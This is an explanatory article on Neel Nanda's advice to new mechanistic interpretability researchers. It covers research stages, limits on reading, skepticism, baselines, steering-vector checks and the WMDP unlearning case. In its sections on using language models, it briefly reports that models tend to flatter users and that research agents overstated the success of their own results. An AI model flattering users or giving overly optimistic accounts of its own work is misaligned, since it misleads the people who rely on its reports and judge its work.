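# Neel Nanda on common mistakes by new mechanistic interpretability researchers

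## What is Nanda's advice to newcomers, and what is it based on?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its behaviour, using its weights and activations. The weights are the numbers set by training, and the activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. Anyone with a copy of a network can print these numbers, but they have no labels to show which relate to French, for example, and which to anger. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has mentored dozens of new researchers in the field and written several guides for newcomers. He spends much of them warning about mistakes beginners tend to make.

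One of Nanda's starter exercises gives an idea of the work. The student takes GPT-2 Small, an old language model that runs on a free online notebook, and has a newer model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. GPT-2 processes all 64 while the student records its activations at a middle layer. The student then averages each group and subtracts:

v = mean(happy activations) − mean(sad activations)

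The result, v, is a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. While GPT-2 writes new text, the student adds a multiple of v to the activations at that layer, and a second model rates how happy the text seems. If v works, the ratings rise, but the size of the multiple matters a great deal, so the student has to try several.

Other standard techniques can start from the same prompts. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they carry some piece of information, here whether the prompt was happy or sad. A probe can succeed even if the model never uses that information. In activation patching, the student tests which activations affect the output by replacing those from a run on a sad prompt, a few at a time, with those from a run on a happy one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations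 as a combination of a few, ideally interpretable, components. Nanda (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders*, described it as a technique for interpreting which concepts a model's activations represent. SAEs help most when the researcher does not know in advance what to look for.

A researcher can show that GPT-2 writes gloomier text after a gloomy prompt just by varying the prompt. This is a black-box method, meaning one that studies a model only through its inputs and outputs. With newer models, black-box methods also include reading the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

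Three more terms describe ways to check a result. A baseline is the result of a plausible alternative method, used for comparison with a new method. For the steering vector, the obvious baseline is the result of a prompt that asks for cheerful text. A sanity check is a quick test with a predictable outcome if the experiment works as believed. For instance, a random vector of the same length as v should not make the text happier. An ablation removes one part of a method or model to see whether the result depends on it.

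Researchers disagree about what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Nanda includes any attempt to understand a model through its internals, but excludes steering vectors used only to control behaviour. Others have had a narrower and more ambitious goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described the historical focus of the team at the AI company Anthropic as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. For a survey of the field, Nanda sends newcomers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review he co-wrote with researchers from Anthropic, MIT, Apollo Research and elsewhere. He warns them not to defer to it too much, because opinionated people who disagree with one another wrote its various sections.

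### The guides

According to Longterm Wiki's *About Neel Nanda*, Nanda worked on language model interpretability at Anthropic under Chris Olah before joining Google DeepMind, and created TransformerLens, a widely used software library for interpretability experiments. His habit of writing for newcomers grew out of an effort to overcome a paralysing perfectionism. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, recounts that Nanda challenged himself to publish a blog post every day for a month, and that those posts helped start the field.

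Nanda wrote his first guides in 2022 and 2023. They were a set of concrete steps for getting started, a long list of open problems, and a shorter version of the steps for a weekend hackathon. He was already telling readers to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with model internals, and he wanted their first projects to feel more like a hackathon than a two-month internship.

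In 2025 Nanda's focus shifted from what to learn to how to do research. *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), published on 26 April, divides a project into stages. Companion posts cover research mindsets and "research taste", his term for the intuitions that let an experienced researcher pick good problems and experiments. He published a post on writing machine learning papers in May. In September he combined all of this in *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, a curriculum that runs from linear algebra to job applications and is the fullest statement of his advice.

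The only notable addition to the September 2025 guide is a note of 1 December 2025 that links to newer posts on his team's approach. Among them is Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced the team's turn away from full reverse engineering. Nanda's forum posts in autumn 2026 were mostly research results and a hiring notice, and included no new guide for beginners. The closest thing to a statement from 2026 is MATS's *Neel Nanda*, which describes his stream at MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers. It advises starting from a safety problem that can be studied in today's models, then using "whatever is the right tool for the job", which may be a close study of internals or simply reading the model's written reasoning. The software and models that the September 2025 guide recommends have aged, as Nanda expected,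 but its advice on how to work depends much less on them.

### Four stages, and skills ordered by feedback

Nanda divides research into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Ideation means choosing a problem. During exploration, the researcher gathers information without a firm hypothesis. They might start with a vague question, such as what changes inside a language model when its developers train it to chat, and then run many quick experiments, plot the results and read the model's outputs. Understanding begins once there is a hypothesis to test. In Nanda's example, the researcher now asks whether the model stores a summary of the user's message at the special marker that ends the user's turn, and looks for evidence for and against this. Distillation turns the outcome into a few claims with enough support to persuade a sceptical reader, which is harder than persuading oneself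 because the reader has not seen everything the researcher has.

People move back and forth between these stages, and often return to the second after a strange result in the third. The division matters to beginners mainly because they can mistake which stage they are in. In Nanda's experience, junior researchers who feel stuck early in a project usually think they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They feel bad for not having a hypothesis and an obvious next step, but working out what is going on and what the plan should be often takes more than half of a project.

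Alongside the stages he sorts research skills by how long a person must wait to find out whether they did the thing well.

| Wait for feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to change direction; spotting a bad idea before spending a project on it |
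| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

Nanda argues that people learn by trying things and seeing how they turn out, so they learn fastest where they get feedback fastest. Someone debugging experiments gets many corrections in a day, while someone choosing research problems may get only a handful in a year. He therefore tells newcomers to start with the skills at the top of the table and to "cheat" on any lower ones they need in the meantime, such as by extending a published paper or taking a problem from a mentor.

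Most of his warnings follow from this. He caps preparation at about a month because months of reading produce almost no feedback on any of these skills. Agonising over the best first project means starting with the skill that takes longest to learn. Clinging to that project is also a mistake, since the newcomer chose it before having the judgement to choose well. So he prescribes throwaway projects of one to five days, then sprints of one or two weeks, after each of which the default is to move on. He is enthusiastic about mentors for the same reason. Taste takes a long time to acquire but very little time to use, so an experienced researcher can provide much of it in a weekly meeting.

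Nanda warns about false results because the skills in the table's first row take different amounts of time to learn. A beginner can soon run an experiment and get a striking plot. Noticing a subtle bug takes longer to learn, and Nanda lists spotting an "interpretability illusion", a result that seems to support a claim but does not, among the slow skills. For a while, then, new researchers can produce results faster than they can find the flaws in them, so Nanda advises them to treat every result as false until it has survived serious attempts to disprove it. Novices also often become convinced of a research direction well before they learn not to be convinced by bad ones.

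Nanda also warns that newcomers write unclearly because they forget that the reader has not spent weeks on the project. He warns too that they take up exhausted topics because the papers they read to catch up are a year or two behind what specialists now think.

### Where he sees the mistakes

Nanda observes newcomers mainly through his stream at MATS. MATS reports planning for 120 fellows and 100 mentors across the whole programme in summer 2026, and most applicants go through a common procedure. For the winter 2027 round, MATS asked applicants for written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who advanced on the empirical side were also given a coding assessment of three to five hours.

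Nanda has asked applicants to do a short research project. They choose an interpretability problem, work on it for about 12 hours (20 at most, with up to two more for a summary), and send in what they learned. General study beforehand does not count towards the limit. About 32 applicants enter a five-week online phase, with three weeks of part-time preparation followed by a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight, chosen largely for their work in the sprint, go on to twelve weeks of full-time work in person. Each pair writes a paper and meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week. The call for the summer of 2026 kept these numbers. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, also gave the figures of about 32 and about eight, and explained that Nanda's applications open before the other streams' to make room for the extra training phase.

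Nanda hopes to learn something new from an application. In practice, that means it should present a hypothesis and the evidence for and against it, and explain both clearly. The qualities he values include scepticism, pragmatism, technical skill and good taste in problems, and he advises applicants to try the obvious method before a sophisticated one. They may use language models as freely as they would in real research, but he rejects write-ups that read like careless machine output. He gives little weight to credentials, and five of the eight people in one cohort's final phase had hardly any experience in the field.

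This gives him an unusually good view of beginners' work. He reads short projects that people did without supervision, then follows a smaller group through the sprint and a handful week by week through a whole paper. By August 2025 he had mentored about 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS, and the programme's page for his stream now gives the number of scholars as around 60. If he reports that newcomers often skip a baseline or get too attached to their first idea, he has very likely seen it many times.

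It is harder to tell whether his remedies work. The people he knows best are the scholars he mentors, who had already spent a dozen hours or more on an application and twice beaten most of the competition. Nanda reports that the typical scholar publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a leading machine learning conference, but they also have his weekly help, and nobody has compared them with similar people who worked some other way. The tools have changed too. He found one recent cohort strikingly better than the cohort of six months before and attributed a good part of the difference to better language models for coding, so a mentor could easily credit his advice with improvements that had other causes. The guides are best read as the judgement of an experienced supervisor, which is valuable in a field this young, rather than as a tested method of training.

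Nanda calls his September 2025 guide deliberately opinionated. In a footnote, he explains that by "mistake" he means "I often see people do this and think it's suboptimal for them", and that he is not ruling it out as part of a good way to learn research. He has also long recognised that warning people against one error can push them into the opposite one. In his early getting-started guide, he warned beginners against being too ambitious, but added that many readers needed to hear the reverse, because people can start research without being experts or having years of experience. In the later guide, he gives several such pairs of warnings. He advises beginners not to get too attached to a first project, but also not to switch ideas so quickly that they never learn how to get unstuck. He cautions against spending days on one anomaly, but also against doing so many things superficially that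 none becomes interesting. Which warning applies depends on the person, and someone new to research may struggle to judge that alone.

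## When should a newcomer stop reading and start running experiments?

Nanda thinks newcomers should start running experiments after a month of reading at most. In *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, he describes a common mistake among academic types, who spend months reading as many papers as they can before writing any code. He argues that interpretability is an empirical science, so people find out what they need to know by working on something. For example, a student whose steering vector turns GPT-2's output into gibberish has a good reason to look up how large the activations at that layer usually are. If the student had read that fact before the experiment, it would have been one of hundreds, and they would have had no way to tell it was useful.

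Nanda does not expect newcomers to feel ready at the end of the month. They will still have gaps in their knowledge, which they can fill later, if necessary by pausing a project for half a day to learn some background.

### The timetable

| Stage | Length | Work | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | One month at most | Tutorials, core techniques, some papers | When the month is up, finished or not |
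| Mini-projects | Two to four weeks | Throwaway projects of one to five days each | When a project stops teaching much |
| Sprints | Open-ended | Projects of one to two weeks each | After each sprint, unless the project is going very well |

Nanda counts a month as about 200 working hours, so someone studying part-time can take longer. The student codes a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and learns activation patching, linear probes and SAEs well enough to use them on GPT-2 Small. Looking things up is fine, as long as the student can explain the core of each technique to a friend. Nanda recommends practicing with ARENA, a set of coding tutorials by Callum McDougall, but he marks only a few parts as essential because there are far too many to finish. Linear algebra is the only mathematics he treats as essential.

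Students use the mini-projects to practise exploration and hypothesis testing. After each one, they spend at least an hour reviewing what they tried, what mistakes they made and what they would do differently. They end each sprint with a similar review and decide whether to continue. Someone who started full-time at the beginning of January could finish several mini-projects by the end of February and a first sprint by mid-March.

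Nanda recommends the mini-projects even to people with research experience in other fields. He expects these researchers to go through them faster, but thinks interpretability is different enough that they will have to relearn some of their instincts.

### How to read papers

Newcomers keep reading through all three stages, but Nanda wants them to study only a few papers closely. For most papers, the abstract or a summary is enough, perhaps with a few questions to a language model. He wants everyone to read at least one paper in full while learning the basics, write a summary of it, and be able to explain what problem the researchers wanted to solve. For later reading, he suggests stopping after the introduction, predicting the methods and main results, and then reading on to compare. This gives people some practice in judging research without the months that a project of their own would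 take.

Ethan Perez gives similar advice in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), which covers experiments on language models but excludes interpretability. He considers reading papers "generally not very important" because people learn more from running their own experiments. He makes exceptions at the start of a project, when a very relevant paper comes out partway through, and in areas where others have already done a lot of relevant work. He usually stops reading a loosely related paper once he has the main idea, but he reads all of a directly related one, sometimes including the appendix.

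Nanda's advice to start experiments early mostly fits with his warnings against repeating known work and ignoring the literature, because those warnings matter more in the longer projects that come later. He considers accidental repetition a common mistake in the field, and he points out that nobody will believe a researcher who does not know the standard checks and comparisons. But repetition does no harm in a throwaway project, and several of the starter projects he suggests are replications. When a beginner asked how to tell whether a question is new, Nanda replied that this is a matter of research taste and that people starting out should not care about it. Once they reach the longer projects and have a specific question, he wants them to search for earlier work before they begin, which is quick with language models, and to study the most relevant papers properly.

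Some people may carry habits from their first projects into later ones, though. Erik Jenner, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, published a list of mistakes he made over two years of research. He looked into related work too late several times, and did not think early enough about how his own work would differ from it. Drafting a paper outline forced him to confront that question.

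### Choosing a first project

People who have stopped reading can lose just as much time choosing what to do. In the comments under the guide, a recent graduate asked Nanda whether to spend hours, days or weeks deciding between interpretability and other areas of AI safety. He answered that a small weekend project would probably teach them more about whether they wanted to do this work than a lot of reading and thinking. He said trying things helps less with judging how an area of research would make AI safer, and that it is worth understanding the key recent papers in each area. But he sees many people "obsessing over finding the optimal thing to do" and never doing anything. One reader recognised this in themselves, saying each article they found convinced them to do something else until they found the next one.

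Experienced researchers do not necessarily choose projects by careful deduction either. In an interview with Henry Sleight, *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez said he does not have particularly strong intuitions about alignment. He tries a problem if he thinks it is probably important and that he can make progress on it.

Nanda tells beginners to accept that they will not find the best project, but to avoid projects that need too much computing power or build on highly technical papers. Training cross-layer transcoders, networks that approximate the computations inside a model across several layers, is an example of the first kind. In either case, a beginner may get only one or two results in five days and be unable to tell why an experiment failed.

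A commenter on the guide agreed that people without much machine learning experience should avoid large training runs, because they would waste money on mistakes and get through few experiments. But the commenter also argued that training models on many graphics processors at once teaches skills that employers in industry want. Nanda likewise says that weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down seemingly promising researchers, and he acknowledges that his curriculum prepares people for independent research, not for the large shared codebases of an AI company. Someone who wants to work at one will eventually need that experience, but a five-day project is a poor place to get it.

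### Five days on one project

One of Nanda's suggested starter projects is to take the truth probes from *Geometry of Truth*, a paper about how language models represent true and false statements, and replicate them on a newer model. The student then looks for settings where the probes fail.

On day 1, the student reads the paper closely, picks a small open model and collects a few hundred simple statements, half true ("Paris is in France") and half false ("Paris is in Spain"). They record the model's activations at the end of each statement, train a linear probe on most of these activations and check whether it classifies the rest correctly.

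**Day 2.** The student has no hypothesis yet, so they explore by trying other layers, topics and phrasings of the statements, and by reading the examples that the probe gets wrong. Where experiments are quick, Nanda suggests aiming for a new plot every few minutes. Before any experiment that takes more than half an hour, he wants people to consider whether something quicker would teach them as much. The student keeps a log of results and a separate page of the most interesting ones. By evening they have noticed that the probe works well on new cities but gets sentences containing "not" backwards.

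**Day 3.** Now there is something to test. Perhaps the probe detects whether the city and the country belong together, and has nothing to do with truth. The training sentences could not separate these two possibilities, because a sentence without "not" is true exactly when the city and country match. Negated sentences can:

| Sentence | True? | City and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
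| Paris is in Spain | No | No |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |

A probe for truth should score the first and third sentences highly, while a probe for matching should score the first and fourth highly. Before running the test, the student sets a timer for five minutes and lists other explanations for what they saw. For instance, the word "not" might lower the score of any sentence that contains it, in which case the third and fourth sentences would both score low.

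On day 4, the student tries to fix the problem by training a new probe on all four kinds of sentence. They test it on cities left out of the training data, then on a topic that was also left out.

On day 5, they repeat any result they doubt, write a page of notes and do the review. They may find that they spent half of day 2 comparing layers that all gave the same result. Then they start something else, even if the new probe still fails in an interesting way.

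Nanda regards getting unstuck as a skill people can practise. Most of his suggestions are ways to get more raw material, such as reading the model's outputs, changing the prompt, looking through the dataset, or training a probe for some other concept. Another is to set a five-minute timer and write down anything that seems curious or worth trying. He recommends the same short brainstorm for explaining an odd result, finding flaws in a hypothesis, and deciding what to do next. It stops people from simply running the first experiment that comes to mind.

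### When to change course

In a mini-project, someone who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can drop the problem. In longer projects, Nanda thinks a researcher should probably try a different approach after five hours without learning anything new, and should seriously consider moving to something else after two days. He also suggests setting a timer every hour or two as a reminder to check whether the work is making progress.

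A failed experiment that rules something out still counts as learning, so it doesn't count against the two-hour limit. The student who found that the probe fails on negated sentences had a productive day. Perez likewise calls every experiment a win if it teaches the researcher something about the problem, and he thinks it is fine to switch projects when the returns diminish. But his experiments take longer. He likes to test early ideas with experiments that take a day or less, and he keeps frequent runs under about 16 hours so that he can start them in the evening and have results by morning. Nanda has pointed out that interpretability experiments often take minutes or even seconds, which makes a two-hour limit reasonable in that field, though it would make little sense for someone waiting on an overnight training run.

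The limits also help people who give up too easily, since twenty minutes of confusion is shorter than any of them. Clinging to an idea is harder to correct. Jenner wasted a lot of time on an idea about mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model produces its output through an unusual internal process. He knew from general research advice that people get too attached to their ideas, and someone told him he might be doing so, but most of the ideas that had excited him before had more or less worked. He also spent too long building a software library for the topic, which made some experiments easy and left him reluctant to try others that did not fit it. He later wrote that it is "way harder to learn from other people's mistakes than from your own".

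If Jenner is right, lists of warnings, including Nanda's, will not help beginners very much. The timetable may help more, because it lets people make the same mistakes on short projects. Someone who refuses to give up on a bad mini-project loses about a week and has a mistake of their own to learn from. Nanda similarly says that beginners who feel certain an idea will be a great success often learn a good lesson from finding out once or twice that they were wrong. On longer projects, a mentor can press them to move on, which Nanda considers one of the most valuable things he does for his MATS scholars.

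### Language models as tutors and assistants

Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that anyone entering a field without using language models was making a mistake. He complained mainly that people use them too passively, such as by asking for a summary of a paper, which leaves them unable to tell whether they have understood it. He recommends asking for exercises and questions instead, or explaining the paper to the model in one's own words and asking what is wrong or missing. Because models tend to flatter the user, he suggests presenting the explanation as the work of a friend who wants brutally honest criticism. If a question matters, he puts it to several models and has one of them compare the answers and combine the best parts.

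Nanda advises people working through a tutorial to use a language model only as a tutor and never paste in its code. In a research project, though, he thinks it is a mistake not to have models help with the programming. In September 2025 he preferred Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, to Claude Code, an agent that can write and run whole programs. He called Claude Code "tempting but bad for learning and iteration", and found it easier to read the AI's code in Cursor. He expected his advice on learning with language models to become outdated quickly.

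Others have since gone much further. *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, recommends that agents write all of the code for a 30-hour project. It argues that 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research, and that participants should practise choosing experiments and changing their minds when the results surprise them. Experienced researchers have changed how they work too. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher quoted by Willison (2026), used to put together a clumsy first test of an idea himself or ask a student to run one, but now he gives the question to Claude Code.

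Coding agents could strengthen Nanda's argument about feedback. People take a long time to learn which experiments to run partly because each one used to take hours or days to code. If an agent can return a first answer the same afternoon, a beginner can choose many more experiments in a week and see how those choices turn out. That makes months of reading even harder to justify and weakens the case for mastering experiment code first.

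But the beginner still has to work out whether the answer is right. In *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes giving an agent a DNA model, an SAE and a bacterium's genome, and asking it to find interesting components. The agent found one that human researchers had already reported, which responded to a known type of gene. But Goodfire found that agents using 2025 models were too optimistic about their own results, and that human checking was becoming the bottleneck. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) also describes reviewing and trusting the agents' work as the bottleneck. Goodfire expects researchers at all levels to do more supervising, which would leave newcomers judging experiments they have never learned to run themselves.

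In *Vibe Coding* (2025), David Bau distinguishes between giving an AI small tasks while staying fully informed and having it build things more complex than one has time to understand. Newcomers can slip from the first into the second without noticing. In early 2026, a MATS fellow tried running four experiments at once with agents, found critical flaws in all of them, and settled on two at a time. BlueDot tells participants to keep questioning the model about its code until they are confident it implements the experiment they intended. To do that, they need to know what could go wrong, and writing simple experiments by hand for a few weeks is still a good way to learn.

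## How do newcomers come to believe and publish results that are wrong?

Nanda's rule is to assume a result is false until it survives serious attempts to disprove it. Most beginners would accept this, but he thinks the rule is hard to follow because researchers who aren't sceptical enough don't notice. Someone who has missed a bug has a convincing plot and a next experiment to run, just like someone whose code is correct. He therefore thinks that resolving to be more sceptical achieves little, and that people need specific exercises. One is to imagine an obnoxious critic who rejects every piece of evidence, and to work out which experiment would leave the critic with no objections.

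Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers were not sceptical enough. This is his opinion and isn't based on a systematic count. In September 2025 he wrote that he was sure at least one paper he had co-written in the previous year or two was substantially false.

Nanda often dismisses a paper because he can see a simple, boring explanation that the researchers never tested. Suppose a student deletes the output of GPT-2's first block of neurons, finds that the model can no longer continue a sad story, and concludes that this block handles sadness. The block may instead matter enormously on every input, which the student could test by checking whether the same deletion also stops the model from continuing a recipe.

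Nanda relaxes the standard in some cases. During exploration, a false belief does little harm if the researcher keeps running quick experiments that could expose it, and too much doubt would stop them from following up a good hunch. He also accepts thin evidence for a minor claim that was already plausible, but he wants the full effort for the claims that a paper depends on.

### Why he distrusts exciting results

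Nanda argues that most true results are not exciting, but a fair number of false ones are. An exciting result is therefore more likely to be false than an ordinary one. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, and their experiments detect a real effect 80% of the time (the power of the test) and wrongly find one 5% of the time when there is none. Perhaps 10% of ordinary hypotheses are true, but only 2% of exciting ones.

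| Hypotheses | False-positive rate | True ones detected | False alarms | Share of positive results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (100 of 1,000 true) | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Exciting (20 of 1,000 true) | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Exciting (20 of 1,000 true) | 0.1% | 16 | 1 | 94% |

The experiments in the first two rows are equally good, but a positive result is probably right in one and probably wrong in the other. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while keeping the power at 80% makes a positive result probably right in both. For a standard statistical test, that takes a little more than twice as much data.

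In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (May 2025), Nanda advises against the usual p-value threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. In exploratory work, he would doubt any result without a p-value below 0.001, because the number of possible hypotheses is vast. For example, a student might test each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers for an effect that none of them has. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% at the 0.05 threshold and about 1% at 0.001.

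He quotes figures from Gordon and colleagues (2021) on 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and those between 0.005 and 0.05 only 28%. Results just under the 0.05 threshold replicate less often partly because real effects usually produce p-values well below it. At 80% power, a real effect produces a p-value below 0.01 about 59% of the time, and one between 0.01 and 0.05 only about 21%. Among the exciting hypotheses in the table, a positive result with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 would be true only about one time in ten.

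The psychology figures may not apply to interpretability, where researchers rarely run tests of this kind. But they can often get more data just by running more prompts, so they have little excuse for relying on a borderline result.

A strict threshold protects only against chance, though. If a bug in the code makes an effect appear, more data will make the effect look more certain. The same is true if the effect is real but has a different cause than the researcher thinks.

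### Checking a happiness vector

Take v, the steering vector from Nanda's starter exercise with 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. Suppose the student adds 8v at GPT-2 Small's middle layer, and the average happiness rating of the text rises from 4 to 6.5 out of 10. The student would like to conclude that v represents happiness and offers a good way to make text happier. Each of these checks could rule out a less interesting explanation:

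| Check | What it could rule out |
|---|---|
| Random vectors as long as 8v | Any push of this size raises the ratings |
| Several strengths, such as 2v, 4v and 16v | The rise is a fluke of one setting |
| Held-out prompts | The method works only on the prompts used to develop it |
| Reading randomly chosen outputs | The rating model is rewarding something other than happy text |
| Ablations | Some steps in the recipe contribute nothing |
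| A prompt that produces cheerful text | A simpler method works at least as well |

The student should try perhaps twenty random vectors, because a single one might happen to make the text happier or sadder. They should choose the strength on one set of prompts and report the result on another. Otherwise they pick the best of several noisy scores and present it as typical.

Held-out prompts also need to cover new subjects. If the model that wrote the 64 prompts put weddings in most of the happy ones and funerals in most of the sad ones, v may push GPT-2 towards weddings. This would look like happiness on a prompt about a family party, but a prompt about plumbing could show whether v makes the text more cheerful or just adds weddings. Reading twenty random outputs would probably reveal the problem, and would also show whether GPT-2 was just repeating the word "happy", which might earn a high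 rating.

For an ablation, the student could use the happy average without subtracting the sad one. If the result is just as good, the sad prompts were unnecessary. Nanda also recommends leaving out each prompt's first token (a word or piece of a word) because its activations are often abnormally large. The student could test whether this matters by putting the token back in.

Nanda particularly emphasises comparing new techniques with prompting. He often sees researchers report that a technique gets decent results without asking whether it beats what people would otherwise use, and simpler methods have outperformed SAEs in such comparisons. With a chat model, the alternative to a steering vector is the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. GPT-2 Small was not trained to follow instructions, so the nearest equivalent is to start the prompt with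 a cheerful sentence.

Researchers should also put as much work into the baseline as into the new method. A student who tried ten strengths at each of three layers should try about thirty opening sentences too. Nanda thinks people are naturally biased against doing this because they would rather improve their own idea than a boring alternative. He suggests checking that the baseline does about as well as it did in earlier papers.

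If the opening sentence works better than v, the student can no longer recommend v as a way to make text cheerful. They may still have learned something about how GPT-2 represents happiness, but the random vectors and the new subjects are more relevant tests of that claim.

### An unlearning method that did not need its direction

Nanda illustrates the value of ablations with a case from machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. Its first version also presented an unlearning method, CUT, built around a vector much like v. The researchers told a model that it was a novice at some hazardous topic, then that it was an expert, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They trained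 the model to shift its activations in this "novice" direction on hazardous text and keep them the same on harmless text.

The method worked, and the paper's first version described it as more precise than pushing activations in a generic direction. Later the team ran more ablations and found that the direction was not responsible. CUT worked because it made the activations much larger, and random vectors of the same size did just as well. The team replaced it with a simpler method, RMU, which trains the model towards this target on hazardous text:

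target activations = c × u

Here u is a random vector of length one, and c scales it. On the model Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

Nanda's summary of the case differs slightly from the paper. He attributes the mistaken claim to the RMU paper and the correction to follow-up work. If by follow-up work he means the revised version, the original team found its own error, and RMU is the name of the corrected method. He also says that the large vector "broke the model". This is fair for hazardous text, but the model kept most of its general knowledge, though it lost some harmless introductory material on viruses and computer security.

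Later work supports the view that the target's size matters. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) found in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that RMU worked less well in later layers, where a model's activations could already be larger than the target. Adjusting c to the size of the activations made the method effective in most layers. The vector's direction can have other effects, however. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one associated with truthfulness, and the models still unlearned but also did better on a test of truthful answers.

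CUT's good scores were real, but random vectors scored the same, so more benchmark questions would not have revealed the mistake. A newcomer who builds a steering vector from contrasting prompts can easily make the same mistake, and can check for it by testing a random vector, which takes a few extra lines of code.

### What counts as enough evidence?

Activation patching can also mislead people. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher replaces some of its activations with those from a run on "The Louvre is in" and looks for the places where this moves the answer towards "Paris". The experiment can find the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, but not those that recognise an English sentence or a statement about a location, because the two prompts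 do not differ in those respects. It also does not show how the model behaves on other kinds of prompts.

The direction of the swap matters too. In another example, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and produces "Prize". Suppose a researcher runs the model on two random words and restores only the copying component to its "Nobel Peace" activations. "Prize" does not come back, because the information about "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron does bring it back, so a beginner could conclude that the neuron is the only component that matters. But in the opposite experiment, which puts activations from the random words into the "Nobel Peace" run, disrupting either component breaks the completion. Restoring activations tests whether they are sufficient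 for a behaviour, and disrupting them tests whether they are necessary.

In real models, disabling a component can make it look less important than it is, because a backup sometimes takes over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest exploring with pairs of prompts that differ in one small way, then confirming with a wide range of prompts. To confirm a proposed mechanism, the researcher disrupts everything outside it and checks that the behaviour survives.

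Sharkey and colleagues set a more demanding goal. They define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. A happiness vector that passed every check in the table might meet the practical part of this definition, but the student might still be unable to predict how GPT-2 would continue a new story. The review also treats testing an explanation as a separate step, which comes after researchers have divided a network into parts and described what each part does. If the test fails, they have to revise the description or divide the network differently. Nanda co-authored both the review and the patching guide, so neither is an independent judgement on his advice.

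Repeating an analysis on a network with the same design but random weights is a stricter control than those Nanda lists. This network has learned nothing, so results from it cannot be evidence of learning. A linear probe might still separate happy prompts from sad ones, because different words produce different activations even when the weights are random. If the probe were right 85% of the time on an untrained copy of GPT-2 and 90% on the real one, the student could attribute only five percentage points of accuracy to training. The control suits probes and SAEs better than steering, because an untrained model produces gibberish with or without a steering vector.

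### From a result to a paper

Researchers can also mislead readers when their experiments work. Nanda warns against cherry-picking, or showing only the most impressive examples, and notes that people can do it by accident. A student who has read 200 outputs from a steered model is likely to remember the five funniest. Nanda wants papers to include randomly chosen examples as well, in an appendix if space is short.

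He also wants the strength of a claim to match the evidence. The student needs only one trustworthy example to claim that at least one direction in GPT-2 Small makes text happier, so cherry-picking does no harm there. They would need to test many models to claim that language models generally have such directions, and they need the carefully tuned baseline to claim that steering is better than prompting. Nanda is happy for a paper to say that its evidence is only suggestive when that is the case.

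Explanations that researchers form after seeing the results deserve less trust, because people can find a way to explain almost any graph. Nanda recommends an informal version of preregistration, in which researchers keep track of what they predicted before each experiment and what they worked out afterwards. Even a correct prediction is not proof. In a project on how small networks learn certain mathematical operations, before the key evidence came in, Nanda worked out which algorithm the networks should use. The evidence fitted and he felt very confident, but later work found that the networks were doing something else, based on the same branch of mathematics.

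When a project produces nothing clear, beginners often strain to find something positive because they think only positive results are worth sharing. Nanda would much rather read a well-analysed negative or inconclusive result than a poorly supported positive one. He also thinks far less of a paper if he notices a serious flaw it doesn't mention, and more highly of it if it acknowledges the flaw and partly addresses it.

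Nanda suggests that before writing a paper, researchers check all the experiments it will mention, or at least three-quarters of them, and repeat the most important ones with a different method where possible. If an AI wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he recommends rewriting it by hand. Some errors are easy to miss because their effects are small. For example, chat models are trained with special markers around each message, and using the wrong markers may make a model perform slightly worse without producing an error message. Comparing the model's score on a standard test with its developer's published score can reveal this.

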